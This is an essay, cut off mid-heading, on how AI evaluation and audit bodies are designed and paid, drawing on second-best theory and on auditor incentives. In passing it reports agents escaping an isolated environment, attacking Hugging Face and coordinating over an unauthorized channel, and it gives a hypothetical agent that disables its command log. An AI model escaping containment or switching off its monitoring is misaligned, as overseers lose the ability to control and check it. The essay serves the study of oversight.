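# How the Design of AI Audit and Evaluation Bodies Affects Their Results

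## Who audits and evaluates AI systems, and what counts as doing it well?

AI evaluation and AI auditing are the two main ways to check whether an advanced AI system and the company that builds it are as safe as the company claims. The companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and a few others) do much of this checking themselves. A small sector of outside bodies has also emerged, made up of charities, consultancies, government institutes and, most recently, private verifiers approved by a state. These bodies differ in who pays them, what they may examine and what they may publish.

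### Evaluation, audit and who does the checking

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. Evaluators typically give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. Some evaluations measure capabilities, such as hacking, and others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned.

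An audit checks a developer's systems, practices or claims against a stated standard and ends in a finding. Suppose a developer has promised to lock down any model that solves more than half of a specific set of hacking tasks. Running the tasks and counting the solutions is evaluation, while checking whether the developer ran them properly and then locked the model down is an audit.

People in the field use "audit" and "evaluation" loosely, and an audit often contains evaluations. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define the audit of a leading developer as one in which outsiders verify the company's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. They grade how much confidence an audit deserves using four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels the auditor relies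 heavily on what the company supplies, while at level four the auditor can rule out any material deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues put the best current practice at level one and think levels three and four are not yet feasible.

An audit is also only as good as the tests it relies on. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results mean much outside the test's specific settings. A developer could therefore pass an honest audit based on a test that measures the wrong thing.

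Audits also differ in who conducts them. In a self-assessment, the developer's own staff evaluate the system, which critics call "grading their own homework." An outside auditor hired by the developer brings a fresh perspective but has a reason to keep the developer as a client. An outside auditor with no stake neither takes the developer's money nor needs its goodwill.

Outsiders with no stake are scarce, at least among those who see confidential information. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, stating that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. "Entirely" seems too strong, since many researchers test public products without asking permission. But Brundage and colleagues judge this work valuable but insufficient, because public information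 rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

The phrase "third-party assessment" covers different jobs. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes confirmation (reviewing the developer's tests and reasoning), robustness (testing the same safety claim with the assessor's own methods) and supplementation (providing the developer with expertise or extra staff). Supplementation may be very useful, but it mostly helps the developer do its own work, so a company that reports this kind of "third-party involvement" has not necessarily had anyone check its claims.

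### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer without step-by-step direction) escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, the attack lasted several days and involved hundreds of agents, which coordinated through a channel they were not authorized to use. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) lists other agent breaches from the same period, including illegal entry into government data and leaks of user information.

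Until then, outside review had been voluntary for developers. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, had told Kahn (2026) in January, in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, that nobody was forcing the companies to work with outside experts and that they more or less wrote their own rules.

In September Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Executives of six companies then signed a White House document with a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". By mid-November Anthropic and OpenAI had named their evaluators, though researchers told Boise State Public Radio that OpenAI's terms fell well short of its promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

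### The bodies at work in late 2026

The best-known non-profit evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, founded in 2022. It measures what AI agents can do unaided, assesses developers' risks and investigates incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. METR says it is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no funding from AI companies, but it uses a significant quantity of free tokens, the units developers use to meter the use of their models. Apollo Research and Transluce also test models for safety risks, and SecureBio specializes in biology.

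Commercial firms sell evaluations. The consulting company Accenture is setting up an evaluation practice with Anthropic through Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Other firms mostly measure how well models perform at paid work, which doesn't show whether the models are safe.

Governments have their own institutes. The UK has the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a tiny office that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, and whose officials were recently asked to report informally to the White House.

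Independent verification organizations (IVOs) are private bodies that a government licenses or designates to check AI systems or developers. They barely exist yet. In 2026, California and Connecticut passed laws to create them. Finally, a developer can set up a standing board that advises or oversees it and reports findings to the developer first.

Five questions separate these bodies, and the usual answers in late 2026 run roughly as follows.

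| Kind of body | Who appoints? | Who pays? | Who grants access? | Who controls publication? | Who must respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit evaluator (METR at Anthropic) | The developer | Donors; developers add free use of models | The developer | The evaluator, apart from narrow redactions that it can dispute in public | No one by law |
| Commercial firm | The developer, as client | The developer | The developer | Depends on the contract; the developer may hold a right of approval | No one, unless the contract provides for it |
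| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | Mostly the developer, by voluntary agreement | The government | No one by law |
| State-designated verifier | A state decides who qualifies; who picks from the list varies | Largely unsettled | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute | Depends on the statute |
| Board created by a developer | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, unless the board's charter provides otherwise | The developer, as far as the charter binds it |

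Evaluators in the same row can differ in what they are allowed to publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator at Anthropic. Those in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish, while those in the upper two can publish without it, subject to redactions. METR is in the top tier and SecureBio is in the lowest, though both are non-profits. So what an evaluator can publish depends much more on the terms of its agreement than on its legal form.

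The access column lists the developer for almost every body already operating, including those the developer neither appoints nor pays. Kalkar and colleagues explain that developers own the data, logs and models an evaluation needs, and therefore largely decide what gets tested, who tests it, and how much of the result anyone else hears about.

### How big the sector is

The sector is small. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for IVO laws, told NPR that it consists of "a few dozens of organizations" worldwide. METR had around 35 employees when Business Insider profiled it, according to Business Standard. It has since secured commitments of about $71 million over six months.

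That is a lot of money for this field. CAISI, the US government's evaluator, gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. In half a year, one charity attracted commitments worth about seven years of CAISI's funding, though the comparison is loose because those commitments may have to last for several years. AVERI, the institute Brundage founded to develop auditing standards, does no audits itself. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to cover 14 staff for two years.

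Investors have put larger sums into measuring performance. LMArena runs a platform where the public compares AI models, and it sells labs evaluations of how well models serve their users. It announced $150 million in new funding, about twice METR's $71 million, at a valuation of $1.7 billion (LMArena, 2026). Vals AI, which tests models on specialized tasks, grew from 8 people to about 30 during 2025 and has raised $40 million, according to Newmoney's *Η ασφάλεια της AI απέναντι στα συμφέροντα μιας αγοράς τρισ*.

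It is less clear whether a lack of money holds the safety evaluators back. Newmoney reports that METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have difficulty with funding, but Barnes has said that METR is short of talent rather than money, and METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000. Her account fits METR's recent fundraising better, though it may not hold for smaller groups. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, also finds too few people with the right skills to staff the verification bodies that legislators have in mind. Kahn points out that people with these skills get lucrative offers from the companies they would be auditing.

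### What makes a body good

Five features of a body's design come up again and again in arguments about these bodies.

Independence is the degree to which a body's income, appointments, access and careers do not depend on what it concludes about the developer. A body that takes no money from developers can still depend on them. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but NPR reports that it disclosed that having free use of their products and working with unreleased models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". Careers can also reduce independence. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, and found the same names recurring across their boards and staff, along with at least one chief executive who used to advise OpenAI. Overlaps like these show an opportunity for bias but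 don't show that any particular finding was biased.

Access covers the models, data, documents, systems and staff that the evaluator may examine. It also includes time, because too little time with a model can limit an evaluation as much as being shown only part of it. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. Under AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

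Transparency is how much of a body's methods, evidence and findings outsiders can see. It differs from access, which is how much the developer shows the evaluator, and a body can have a lot of one with very little of the other. Brundage and colleagues recommend more access than transparency: the auditor sees a great deal, company boards and sometimes regulators get the full report, and the public may get a summary or a redacted version.

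Inclusiveness is how wide a range of people and interests takes part in setting questions, judging evidence or deciding. The concern is that a narrow group will ask narrow questions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people. Kalkar and colleagues think something like this is already happening, because American IVO laws and bills concentrate on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and give little attention to systems such as those that screen job applicants.

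Competence means that the body has the skill and staff to do the work. After the Hugging Face attack, three researchers, two of them from METR, spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI. Their skill was hardly in doubt. But according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

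A body could score well on several of these features without achieving much, so its results are measured separately, in three ways. Discovery means that the body finds the problem. Candour means that it reports what it found, including any adverse finding, which is a conclusion the developer would rather not see reported. Uptake means that someone acts on the report.

Each measure depends on the one before it, so moderate losses at each step compound. If a body found 80% of serious problems, reported 80% of those, and saw action on 80% of the reported ones, only about half of the serious problems would lead to a change.

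A body can also do very well on two measures and fail completely on the third. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator has three weeks to test a new coding agent before its release, and finds that in 9 of 200 long tasks the agent switches off the log that records its commands. The evaluator publishes all of this on time, with the transcripts. The developer has already announced the launch date and releases the agent unchanged. No regulator has the power to object, and no large customer reads the report. The evaluator did excellently on discovery and candour, but there was no uptake of its findings.

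## Does improving one feature of an audit body improve its results?

Improving one feature of an audit body may not improve its results, even if it brings the body closer to the ideal. Funding from outside the developers, access and the right to publish can affect one another. For example, if a developer responds to a publication right by showing the evaluator less, the evaluator can publish its findings but has less information to base them on.

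Economists have a general result about such cases, called the theory of second best. The "second best" is the best outcome attainable when at least one condition of the ideal can't be met. Suppose a monopolist owns a factory that pollutes a river, and no law limits the pollution. The monopolist keeps prices high by limiting output, which also keeps the river cleaner. If a court breaks up the monopoly, prices fall, output rises and the river gets dirtier. People may be better or worse off overall, depending on how much they value cheap goods and clean water, so knowing that one of the two defects is gone isn't enough to tell which.

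### The theorem

Lipsey and Lancaster's *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956, reprinted in 1973) showed that getting as close to perfect competition as possible can fail as a strategy for making markets efficient. The paper responded to a wave of enthusiasm for free markets. Economists had proved that perfectly competitive markets reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Real markets rarely if ever meet the conditions of that proof, and *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2019) recounts the temptation to approximate them as closely as possible.

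Their proof starts with an ordinary problem of choosing the best option under a limit. A function F(x₁, …, xₙ) gives the value of each combination of n quantities, which in the economic version are amounts of n goods. The aim is to make F as large as possible while satisfying a constraint, G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0. The constraint describes what the economy can produce, since making more of one good means making less of another.

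At the best point, every good i satisfies

Fᵢ − λGᵢ = 0

Fᵢ is the extra value from a little more of good i. Gᵢ is the amount of productive capacity that this little more uses up, and λ (the Lagrange multiplier) is the value of a little more capacity. Dividing the condition for good i by the condition for good n removes λ and leaves

Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ

The left side of each equation is how much of good n people would give up for a little more of good i, and the right side is how much of good n the economy has to give up to produce that extra amount. If people would give up three units and the economy has to give up only two, making more of good i leaves people better off. These equations are called the optimum conditions because, when they all hold, no such gain remains for any pair of goods.

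Lipsey and Lancaster then added a constraint that breaks one of them:

F₁ / Fₙ = k × G₁ / Gₙ, where k is not 1

The number k measures the distortion. A monopoly that holds the price of good 1 above its cost would have this effect. Nothing stops the other goods from meeting their old conditions, so it seems sensible to keep them there. But solving the problem again with the new constraint gives a different condition for each good:

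Fᵢ / Fₙ = (βGᵢ + μHᵢ) / (βGₙ + μHₙ)

Here β replaces λ. The new multiplier μ measures the marginal loss of value from the extra constraint, and it is not zero if the constraint binds. Hᵢ measures how a little more of good i would shift the broken condition, by changing what people would trade for good 1 or what good 1 costs to make. The right side reduces to Gᵢ / Gₙ only if Hᵢ / Gᵢ equals Hₙ / Gₙ. Otherwise, the best amount of good i depends partly on its effect on the distortion, which the old condition did not include.

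Lipsey and Lancaster therefore conclude that, once one condition fails, "the other Paretian conditions, although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". It was already known that a constraint could put some goals out of reach. They showed that it can also make the reachable goals the wrong ones to pursue.

The result is more surprising than it may look because F and G are smooth, meaning that a small change in the quantities changes the value only slightly. Wiens gives the example of a doctor who prescribes an ounce each of two medicines and tells the patient that, up to an ounce, more of either is always better. The patient would reasonably conclude that taking nearly the full dose is the next best thing to taking all of it. The theorem shows that this reasoning can fail even in similarly smooth problems, without any sign that it will.

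### From markets to institutions

The mathematics of second best is not specific to goods and prices. Coram (1996), in *Second Best Theories and the Implications for Institutional Design*, a chapter in a volume edited by Robert Goodin, applies the idea to institutions' rules for making decisions, bargaining and voting. If one part of a system cannot meet its ideal conditions, it may be better for the other parts to deviate from theirs too, in ways that are hard to predict. Coram is especially concerned with whether designers of political institutions can safely ignore small changes in rules.

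That concern applies to audit bodies, whose powers often depend on the wording of a contract. A developer might accept an evaluator that can publish everything except trade secrets, but refuse to deal with one that can publish those too. Removing a single clause would then prevent the audit. Such a case lacks the smoothness in Lipsey and Lancaster's model, so a small step towards the ideal can make the results much worse.

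The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule has developed the institutional version furthest. His *System Effects and the Constitution* (2009) describes a "fallacy of division", the mistake of assuming that what is true of a whole must be true of each of its parts. One example is the belief that a constitutional order can be democratic only if each institution in it is democratic. The equivalent mistake in auditing would be to conclude that because an ideal audit system is fully transparent, every body in today's system should publish everything it finds. The reverse mistake, the fallacy of composition, is to assume that a system made of defective parts must be defective. For example, a court can issue balanced rulings even if all its judges are biased, provided that they lean in different directions.

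One defect can also offset another. Vermeule's *Second-Best Democracy* (2006) replies to Sanford Levinson, a legal scholar who wanted a convention to write a more democratic American constitution. Levinson objected that laws are too hard to pass in the United States and that the president has become too powerful. Vermeule pointed out that presidential power grew partly to make up for the difficulty of passing laws, since executive agencies can make rules while Congress is stuck. A convention that curbed the agencies but left Congress as it was would make things worse by Levinson's own standards, possibly worse than any other outcome.

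Partial reform can fail in bargaining too. Vermeule (2010), in *The Invisible Hand in Legal and Political Theory*, borrows a story from the philosopher Jon Elster about two boys who find a cake. One wants all of it and the other wants to split it equally. An adult tells them to compromise and gives three quarters to the greedy boy. The fair-minded boy had in effect already conceded half the cake, and the adult makes him concede again. The same could happen to an evaluator that opened talks with a reasonable proposal on redactions while the developer demanded full control of the report. Vermeule argues that such a mixture of restraint and self-interest can be worse than self-interest on all sides, even if restraint on all sides would be best.

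The effect of improving one feature of an audit body can depend on its other features. Vermeule (2009), in *The Interaction of Democratic Mechanisms*, distinguishes mechanisms that are complements from those that are substitutes, and acknowledges that a designer may not know which they are. Two features are complements if each makes the other more valuable. Access and competence are complements because engineers and logs are each nearly useless without the other. Two features are substitutes if each can do the other's job. A right to publish and a duty to report to a regulator with real powers can both get a serious finding to people outside the developer, so a body that has one gains less from adding the other. Having both may still be worthwhile in case one fails.

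Neither relation makes an improvement harmful by itself. An evaluator with poor access can't make full use of better staff, but hiring them doesn't make it worse. Improving one feature does harm when it weakens another, or when it removes a defect that was limiting the effect of a different defect.

### An illustrative example: publication and access

The numbers in this example are invented. Let p be the evaluator's freedom to publish, running from 0 (the developer controls every word) to 1 (the evaluator publishes whatever it likes). No law requires the developer to grant access. It does so voluntarily, and gives less as p rises:

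access = 1 − 0.8p

The public learns only what the evaluator both sees and may publish, so

public learning = p × (1 − 0.8p)

The public learns nothing when p is 0, even though the evaluator sees everything. When p is 1, the evaluator can publish everything it sees, but it sees only a fifth of the evidence, so public learning is 0.2. Public learning is highest when 1 − 1.6p = 0, which gives p = 0.625. Access is then 0.5 and public learning is 0.3125. The public therefore learns about a third less from an evaluator that insists on full freedom to publish than from one that accepts the restrictions at p = 0.625.

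Now suppose a law fixes access at 0.9 regardless of what the evaluator publishes. Public learning is then 0.9p, which reaches its maximum of 0.9 at p = 1.

| Public learning | Limited publication (p = 0.625) | Full publication (p = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer decides access | 0.3125 | 0.2 |
| Law fixes access at 0.9 | 0.5625 | 0.9 |

Full publication lowers public learning by 0.1125 under the access rule in the first row and raises it by 0.3375 under the rule in the second. The access law raises public learning in both columns. A reformer who can get only one of the two changes should therefore choose the access law, and one who expects to get both should try to get the access law first.

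This result depends on how strongly the developer cuts access in response to publication. If we replace 0.8 with a general number c, access is 1 − cp, and full publication is best whenever c is 0.5 or less. At c = 0.4, an evaluator with full freedom to publish still gets 0.6 of the access, and the public learns 0.6, more than under any restriction. Multiplying access by publication is not enough to produce the result. If access were fixed at 0.2 regardless of what the evaluator published, full publication would still be the best policy, because publishing more would not reduce access.

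So an argument for confidentiality has to show that access would fall a lot without it, not just that access is poor or that the developer dislikes publicity. METR's agreement with Anthropic, which combines deep access with broad freedom to publish, is some evidence against the assumption that freedom to publish reduces access. It shows that a developer can grant both, but it doesn't refute the assumption, because Anthropic may simply have given more of both to the evaluator it trusted most.

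The example also counts only what the public learns. A developer may fix a problem after hearing about it privately, in which case access has some value even if the evaluator publishes nothing. If each unit of access is worth an extra 0.25 for this reason, total value becomes (p + 0.25) × (1 − 0.8p), and the best p falls from 0.625 to 0.5. The example also leaves out the possibility that publication puts pressure on the developer to open up later, which would favour a higher p. Finally, it assumes that the evaluator is equally honest and skilled at every p, and that the developer reduces access smoothly as p rises. If the developer instead gave full access up to p = 0.5 and only a tenth of it beyond that, going slightly over 0.5 would cut public learning from 0.5 to about 0.05.

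### When one-at-a-time improvement is safe

The theorem has an important exception, which Wiens credits to a 1965 article by Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston and to several later economists. The old conditions still hold if F and G are suitably "separable", which roughly means that the quantities do not interact. This is because Hᵢ consists of terms for how good i affects the marginal value and cost of the two goods in the broken condition. If two other goods have no such effects, their H terms are zero, and the old condition between them still holds.

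Some parts of an audit body can plausibly be changed without affecting the rest. This separability is a demanding assumption for an economy with thousands of products, but an audit body has far fewer parts. Training an evaluator's staff to spot errors in their own test code, or correcting a mistake in a published score, is unlikely to make a developer withhold logs. A reformer can make such improvements without first settling who pays the evaluator or what it may publish.

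The theorem also applies to fewer kinds of constraint than people often suppose. Wiens imagines a society whose value is its freedom times its equality times its security, each measured from 0 to 1, with trade-offs between them. The ideal has freedom at about 0.67 and the other two at about 0.76. If something caps equality at 0.6, the best response is to keep freedom at 0.67 and raise security to about 0.96. Freedom and security still meet the optimum condition for the balance between them. If the trade-offs change so that equality and security require giving up more freedom, the best society has less of both, as one would expect. Wiens argues that the theorem gives reason to expect surprising departures from the ideal only when the constraint breaks the ideal balance between two things.

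His example of a broken balance is weaker than the general proof. He holds the balance between freedom and security at the wrong level and concludes that society should also abandon the ideal balance between freedom and equality. But in his equations, equality and security matter only through their product, so breaking the first balance automatically breaks the second, and society has no choice to make. The general theorem doesn't depend on this example, but it is about conditions that can still be met, and here the second condition can't be.

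By Wiens's standard, the publication example is not strictly an instance of the 1956 theorem either. The developer's reaction creates a trade-off between publication and access, and the best policy adjusts to it in a way that would not surprise anyone who knew about the trade-off. The example is second best in a broader sense. *Second-Best Theory* (Boadway, 2017) describes how the field moved from asking whether to apply ideal rules piecemeal to studying policy under realistic limits, including limits on a government's tools. Lacking the power to compel access is one such limit. Both the narrower and the broader theory raise much the same practical worry for audit reform, that a reformer who looks only at publication will miss what happens to access.

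Another limit concerns how closeness to the ideal is measured. Goodin, whom Wiens quotes, imagines a buyer whose ideal car is a new silver Rolls-Royce. If the dealer has none, the buyer may well prefer a year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, although the Ford matches the ideal on two points out of three and the Mercedes on none, because the buyer cares about something deeper than colour and age. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* that getting as close as possible to the ideal may still be right if closeness is measured in things that are good in themselves, that add up independently, and of which more is always better.

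People want independence, access and transparency because they help an evaluator find problems, report them and get them fixed, so these features are not good in themselves in this sense. A body that scores four out of five on a checklist of features may be like the silver Ford. Even discovery, candour and uptake fail Schwarz's test, because each is worth little without the other two. People ultimately want fewer serious problems left in the systems that developers release, and a reduction in those problems is an improvement whatever the body scores on the checklist.

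Finally, the theorem establishes only that partial improvement can do harm. In Vermeule's example, some political parties respect democracy and others want to abolish it. The extremists may win, or they may be split between left and right and cancel each other out. The outcome depends on how the defects are distributed. Because the theorem doesn't give the probability of harm, it can't justify presuming that a particular reform of an audit body will backfire. Anyone who predicts that it will needs to name the feature that will get worse and explain why.

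### How much a reformer has to know

The most serious practical objection is that, to apply the theory, a reformer apparently needs to know how every feature affects every other, and nobody has that knowledge. *The Epistemology of Second Best*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, compares the ideal to the smooth surface of a pond that four jackhammers are churning. Removing all four would restore the calm, but removing only one may make the surface rougher, because its waves may have been cancelling some of the others. A reformer would need to know the shape of the path to the ideal, where they are on it, and how likely they are to reach the end.

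The essay applies the same argument to evidence, and therefore to an investigator's access to it. In its example, an employer fires a worker, and the file shows that she was insubordinate and incompetent. Then the investigator finds a note in which a manager wrote that the company must fire her for organizing a union. But the note is dated April 1, and the manager is a known prankster who wrote similar notes every April Fool's Day for the previous five years. The investigator then learns that the earlier notes are forgeries. Each discovery reverses the verdict, so some of them must have moved the investigator away from the truth. An AI evaluator that has only half of a developer's internal messages could be in the same position.

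Someone who weighs evidence properly will still, on average, judge better with more of it, even though a particular item may mislead. The danger is greater when an interested party chooses the evidence. A developer that decides which half of the messages to hand over can pick the reassuring half, and an evaluator that forgets this may become more confident and less accurate. Evaluators therefore have a reason to choose their own samples, or at least to state who chose them.

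Economists disagree about what to do when nobody knows enough to work out the second best. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that, under quite general conditions, the best policy is then to follow the ideal rules piecemeal. Lipsey disputes this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), stressing that the effect of any one policy change varies with its context. His earlier paper, *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (2007), also criticized general rules for piecemeal improvement and added that practical advice needs narrower goals than the welfare of the whole community. Under Ng's rule, a reformer who does not know how developers will react should push for full publication. In the illustrative example, that would be correct at c = 0.4 but a mistake at c = 0.8.

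In the publication example, a reformer can judge whether a small increase in publication will help without knowing the whole curve. Public learning is publication times access, so it rises as long as access falls by a smaller percentage than publication rises. At p = 0.3, raising publication by a tenth cuts access from 0.76 to 0.736, or about 3%, so the public learns more. The same proportional rise at p = 0.8 reduces public learning, because access drops from 0.36 to about 0.3, or roughly 18%. This rule holds for small steps whatever the shape of the developer's reaction, provided that it is smooth. The reformer only has to estimate how access responds to publication, though even that may be hard to estimate from real audits.

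The rule also suggests that the last steps towards full publication are riskier than the first, because an evaluator that can publish almost nothing has little to lose by asking to publish more.

### Does the theory excuse doing nothing?

Developers could easily abuse second-best arguments. Almost any proposal to strengthen an audit body might have some bad side effect, so a company that dislikes the proposal can always suggest one. Critics have also doubted that second-best theory has practical value. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, originally a Cato Journal article, says it is useful for blackboard demonstrations but cannot advance the analysis of public issues.

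The theory doesn't excuse inaction, because it gives the status quo no special standing. An existing audit arrangement is one combination of features among many, and the theorem doesn't imply that it is the second best. Developers may have settled on it because it suited them. A company that opposes a publication right because access would suffer is making a claim about its own future behaviour, which it can change. It could promise in writing to keep access constant. If it refuses, its claim looks more like a threat than a prediction, which strengthens the case for making access compulsory.

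Historically, the theory has also strengthened the case for government intervention. *Theory of Second Best*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, notes that constraints of this kind restore a potential role for policy in improving welfare. If some markets can't be made perfect, leaving the others alone is no longer obviously right, and a well-chosen intervention may help.

Vermeule's conclusion is more cautious. He writes in *Second-Best Democracy* that even a committed reformer might prefer the current constitution to a partly reformed one. But he accepts that piecemeal reform does not always turn out badly, and he recommends analysing particular reforms in detail. Wiens (2016) reaches a similar position in *Assessing ideal theories*. He argues that the problem of second best does not generally rule out aiming at an ideal, but that people who do so must study causes and compare real alternatives.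 In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, Vermeule defends what the economist Albert Hirschman called the "mature position", because it clears away one-sided arguments and shows decision makers all the relevant risks. For an audit body, those include the risk that a dangerous system is released unexamined while people debate the perfect contract.

The opposite danger is that people settle for the second best and forget why they did. In the example, restricting publication to 0.625 is the right policy only while the developer controls access. The public then learns 0.3125, about a third of what it would learn with an access law and full publication. An evaluator that grows comfortable with its confidentiality agreement, and a government that sees a functioning audit system, may stop pressing for that law. Berg (2019), in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, argues that reformers who make only local comparisons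 run into the problem of second best, while those who insist on a complete ideal can't agree on how to proceed. She proposes "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on what to do next without agreeing on a full theory. For example, a developer, a regulator and an evaluator might all accept a minimum level of access while disagreeing about how open auditing should eventually become.

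A step that makes results worse can be worth taking if it might lead to a larger improvement. Suppose that an evaluator insists on full publication, loses most of its access, and publishes a thin report that shows legislators how little it could see. Public learning falls from 0.3125 to 0.2, but rises to 0.9 if the report leads to the access law. Ignoring the time in between, and assuming that the law would never pass otherwise, insisting on publication produces more public learning on average than accepting the restricted contract if the chance of getting the law is more than about 16%. A reformer who thinks the chance is lower should accept the restricted contract.

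## What happens when the developer chooses and pays its evaluator?

An evaluator that a developer chooses and pays has a financial reason to report favorable results. The theory of second best can't show how much damage this does, but companies in other industries have hired their own auditors for decades, and economists have measured the results in pollution control, vehicle testing and credit rating.

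### How the incentive works

An evaluator that hopes a developer will hire it again has a reason to soften adverse findings, even if nobody at the developer ever mentions future work. The fee for the current job is rarely the problem, as long as it doesn't depend on the result. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $500,000 to test a model, whatever the report concludes. The developer will probably release another model within months, and the evaluator, which has salaries to pay, would like that job as well.

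The developer can also shop for a lenient evaluator. It can ask several firms how they would run the tests and hire the one with the easiest plan, or replace a strict firm after a bad report. Shopping can mislead the public even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose the true risk of some failure is 10%, and three firms estimate it independently, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the developer publishes only the lowest estimate, the published figure will average about 7.5%.

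In *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) modelled how issuers shop for credit ratings. In their model, bias grows as assets become more complex, because raters disagree more and the issuer has a wider spread of ratings to choose from. Evaluators of advanced AI often have few agreed methods, so their conclusions could also vary a lot. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that would stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors.

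Auditors can also shop among the bodies that certify them. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) warn in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* that competing certification schemes could lower their standards to train auditors more cheaply and quickly. A certificate from such a scheme would be weak evidence that the auditor is strict.

Auditors that sell other services to the companies they audit have more to lose from an adverse finding. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen would have risked more than twice the audit fee by offending Enron's managers. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts, and Andersen collapsed soon afterward.

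Some AI evaluators also help the developers they assess. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire, which develops tools for studying the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI debug its training runs while serving as one of its outside assessors. Goodfire will publish its findings, but the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's researchers. This help may make the models safer, but it also gives Goodfire a second reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

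### A condition for candour

Suppose an evaluator has found a serious problem and is deciding whether to report it. If it gives the developer a clean report, the developer rehires it with probability r₀. If it gives an adverse report, that probability is r₁. Future work for the developer is worth V. A suppressed problem comes to light with probability q, and the evaluator then suffers a loss L from lawsuits, departing clients and a damaged name. The expected payoffs are

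clean report: r₀V − qL

adverse report: r₁V

Reporting the problem pays at least as well as hiding it if

qL ≥ (r₀ − r₁)V

The left side is the expected cost of being caught, and the right side is the expected cost of being honest. Suppose V = $2 million, r₀ = 0.9, r₁ = 0.4 and q = 0.1. Honesty then costs the evaluator (0.9 − 0.4) × $2 million = $1 million in expected future work. A suppressed problem has a one in ten chance of being discovered, so L must exceed $10 million for honesty to be the more profitable choice.

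The required loss changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Loss needed for candour to pay |
|---|---|
| None | $10 million |
| Suppressed problems rarely surface (q = 0.02) | $50 million |
| The evaluator also sells consulting (V = $20 million) | $100 million |
| The developer doesn't much mind bad news (r₁ = 0.8) | $2 million |
| Retesting exposes half of suppressed problems (q = 0.5) | $2 million |

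An evaluator can't lose more than it has. If a small firm is worth $3 million, the first case in the table is impossible, and q would have to be at least a third. DeAngelo (1981) argued on similar grounds in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* that large auditors are more trustworthy. A large auditor that hides something for one client could lose many others if the truth comes out, so it has less reason to give in.

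This may explain some evidence that goes against the story of Enron and Andersen. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied American companies in financial distress. They found no significant link between a company's payments to its auditor for other services and the auditor's willingness to warn that the company might fail. They suggest that lawsuits and the risk to reputation keep auditors independent. If a company goes bankrupt without a warning from its auditor, the silent auditor is easy to identify, so both q and L are high.

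For an AI evaluator, q could be much lower. Outsiders might never learn that a model disables its own logs, and if they did, they would still have to show that the evaluator knew. Softening a finding is even safer than hiding it. An evaluator that found repeated sabotage could write that the model "showed some irregularities in logging", and later cite that sentence as proof that it had reported the problem.

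The condition covers only money. Many evaluators took the job because they worry about AI, and some would report a dangerous system regardless of the consequences for themselves. The condition also assumes that the evaluator has already found the problem. An evaluator that wants to avoid awkward findings may search less thoroughly, and outsiders will have trouble telling whether it missed a problem for that reason or through bad luck.

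### The Gujarat trial

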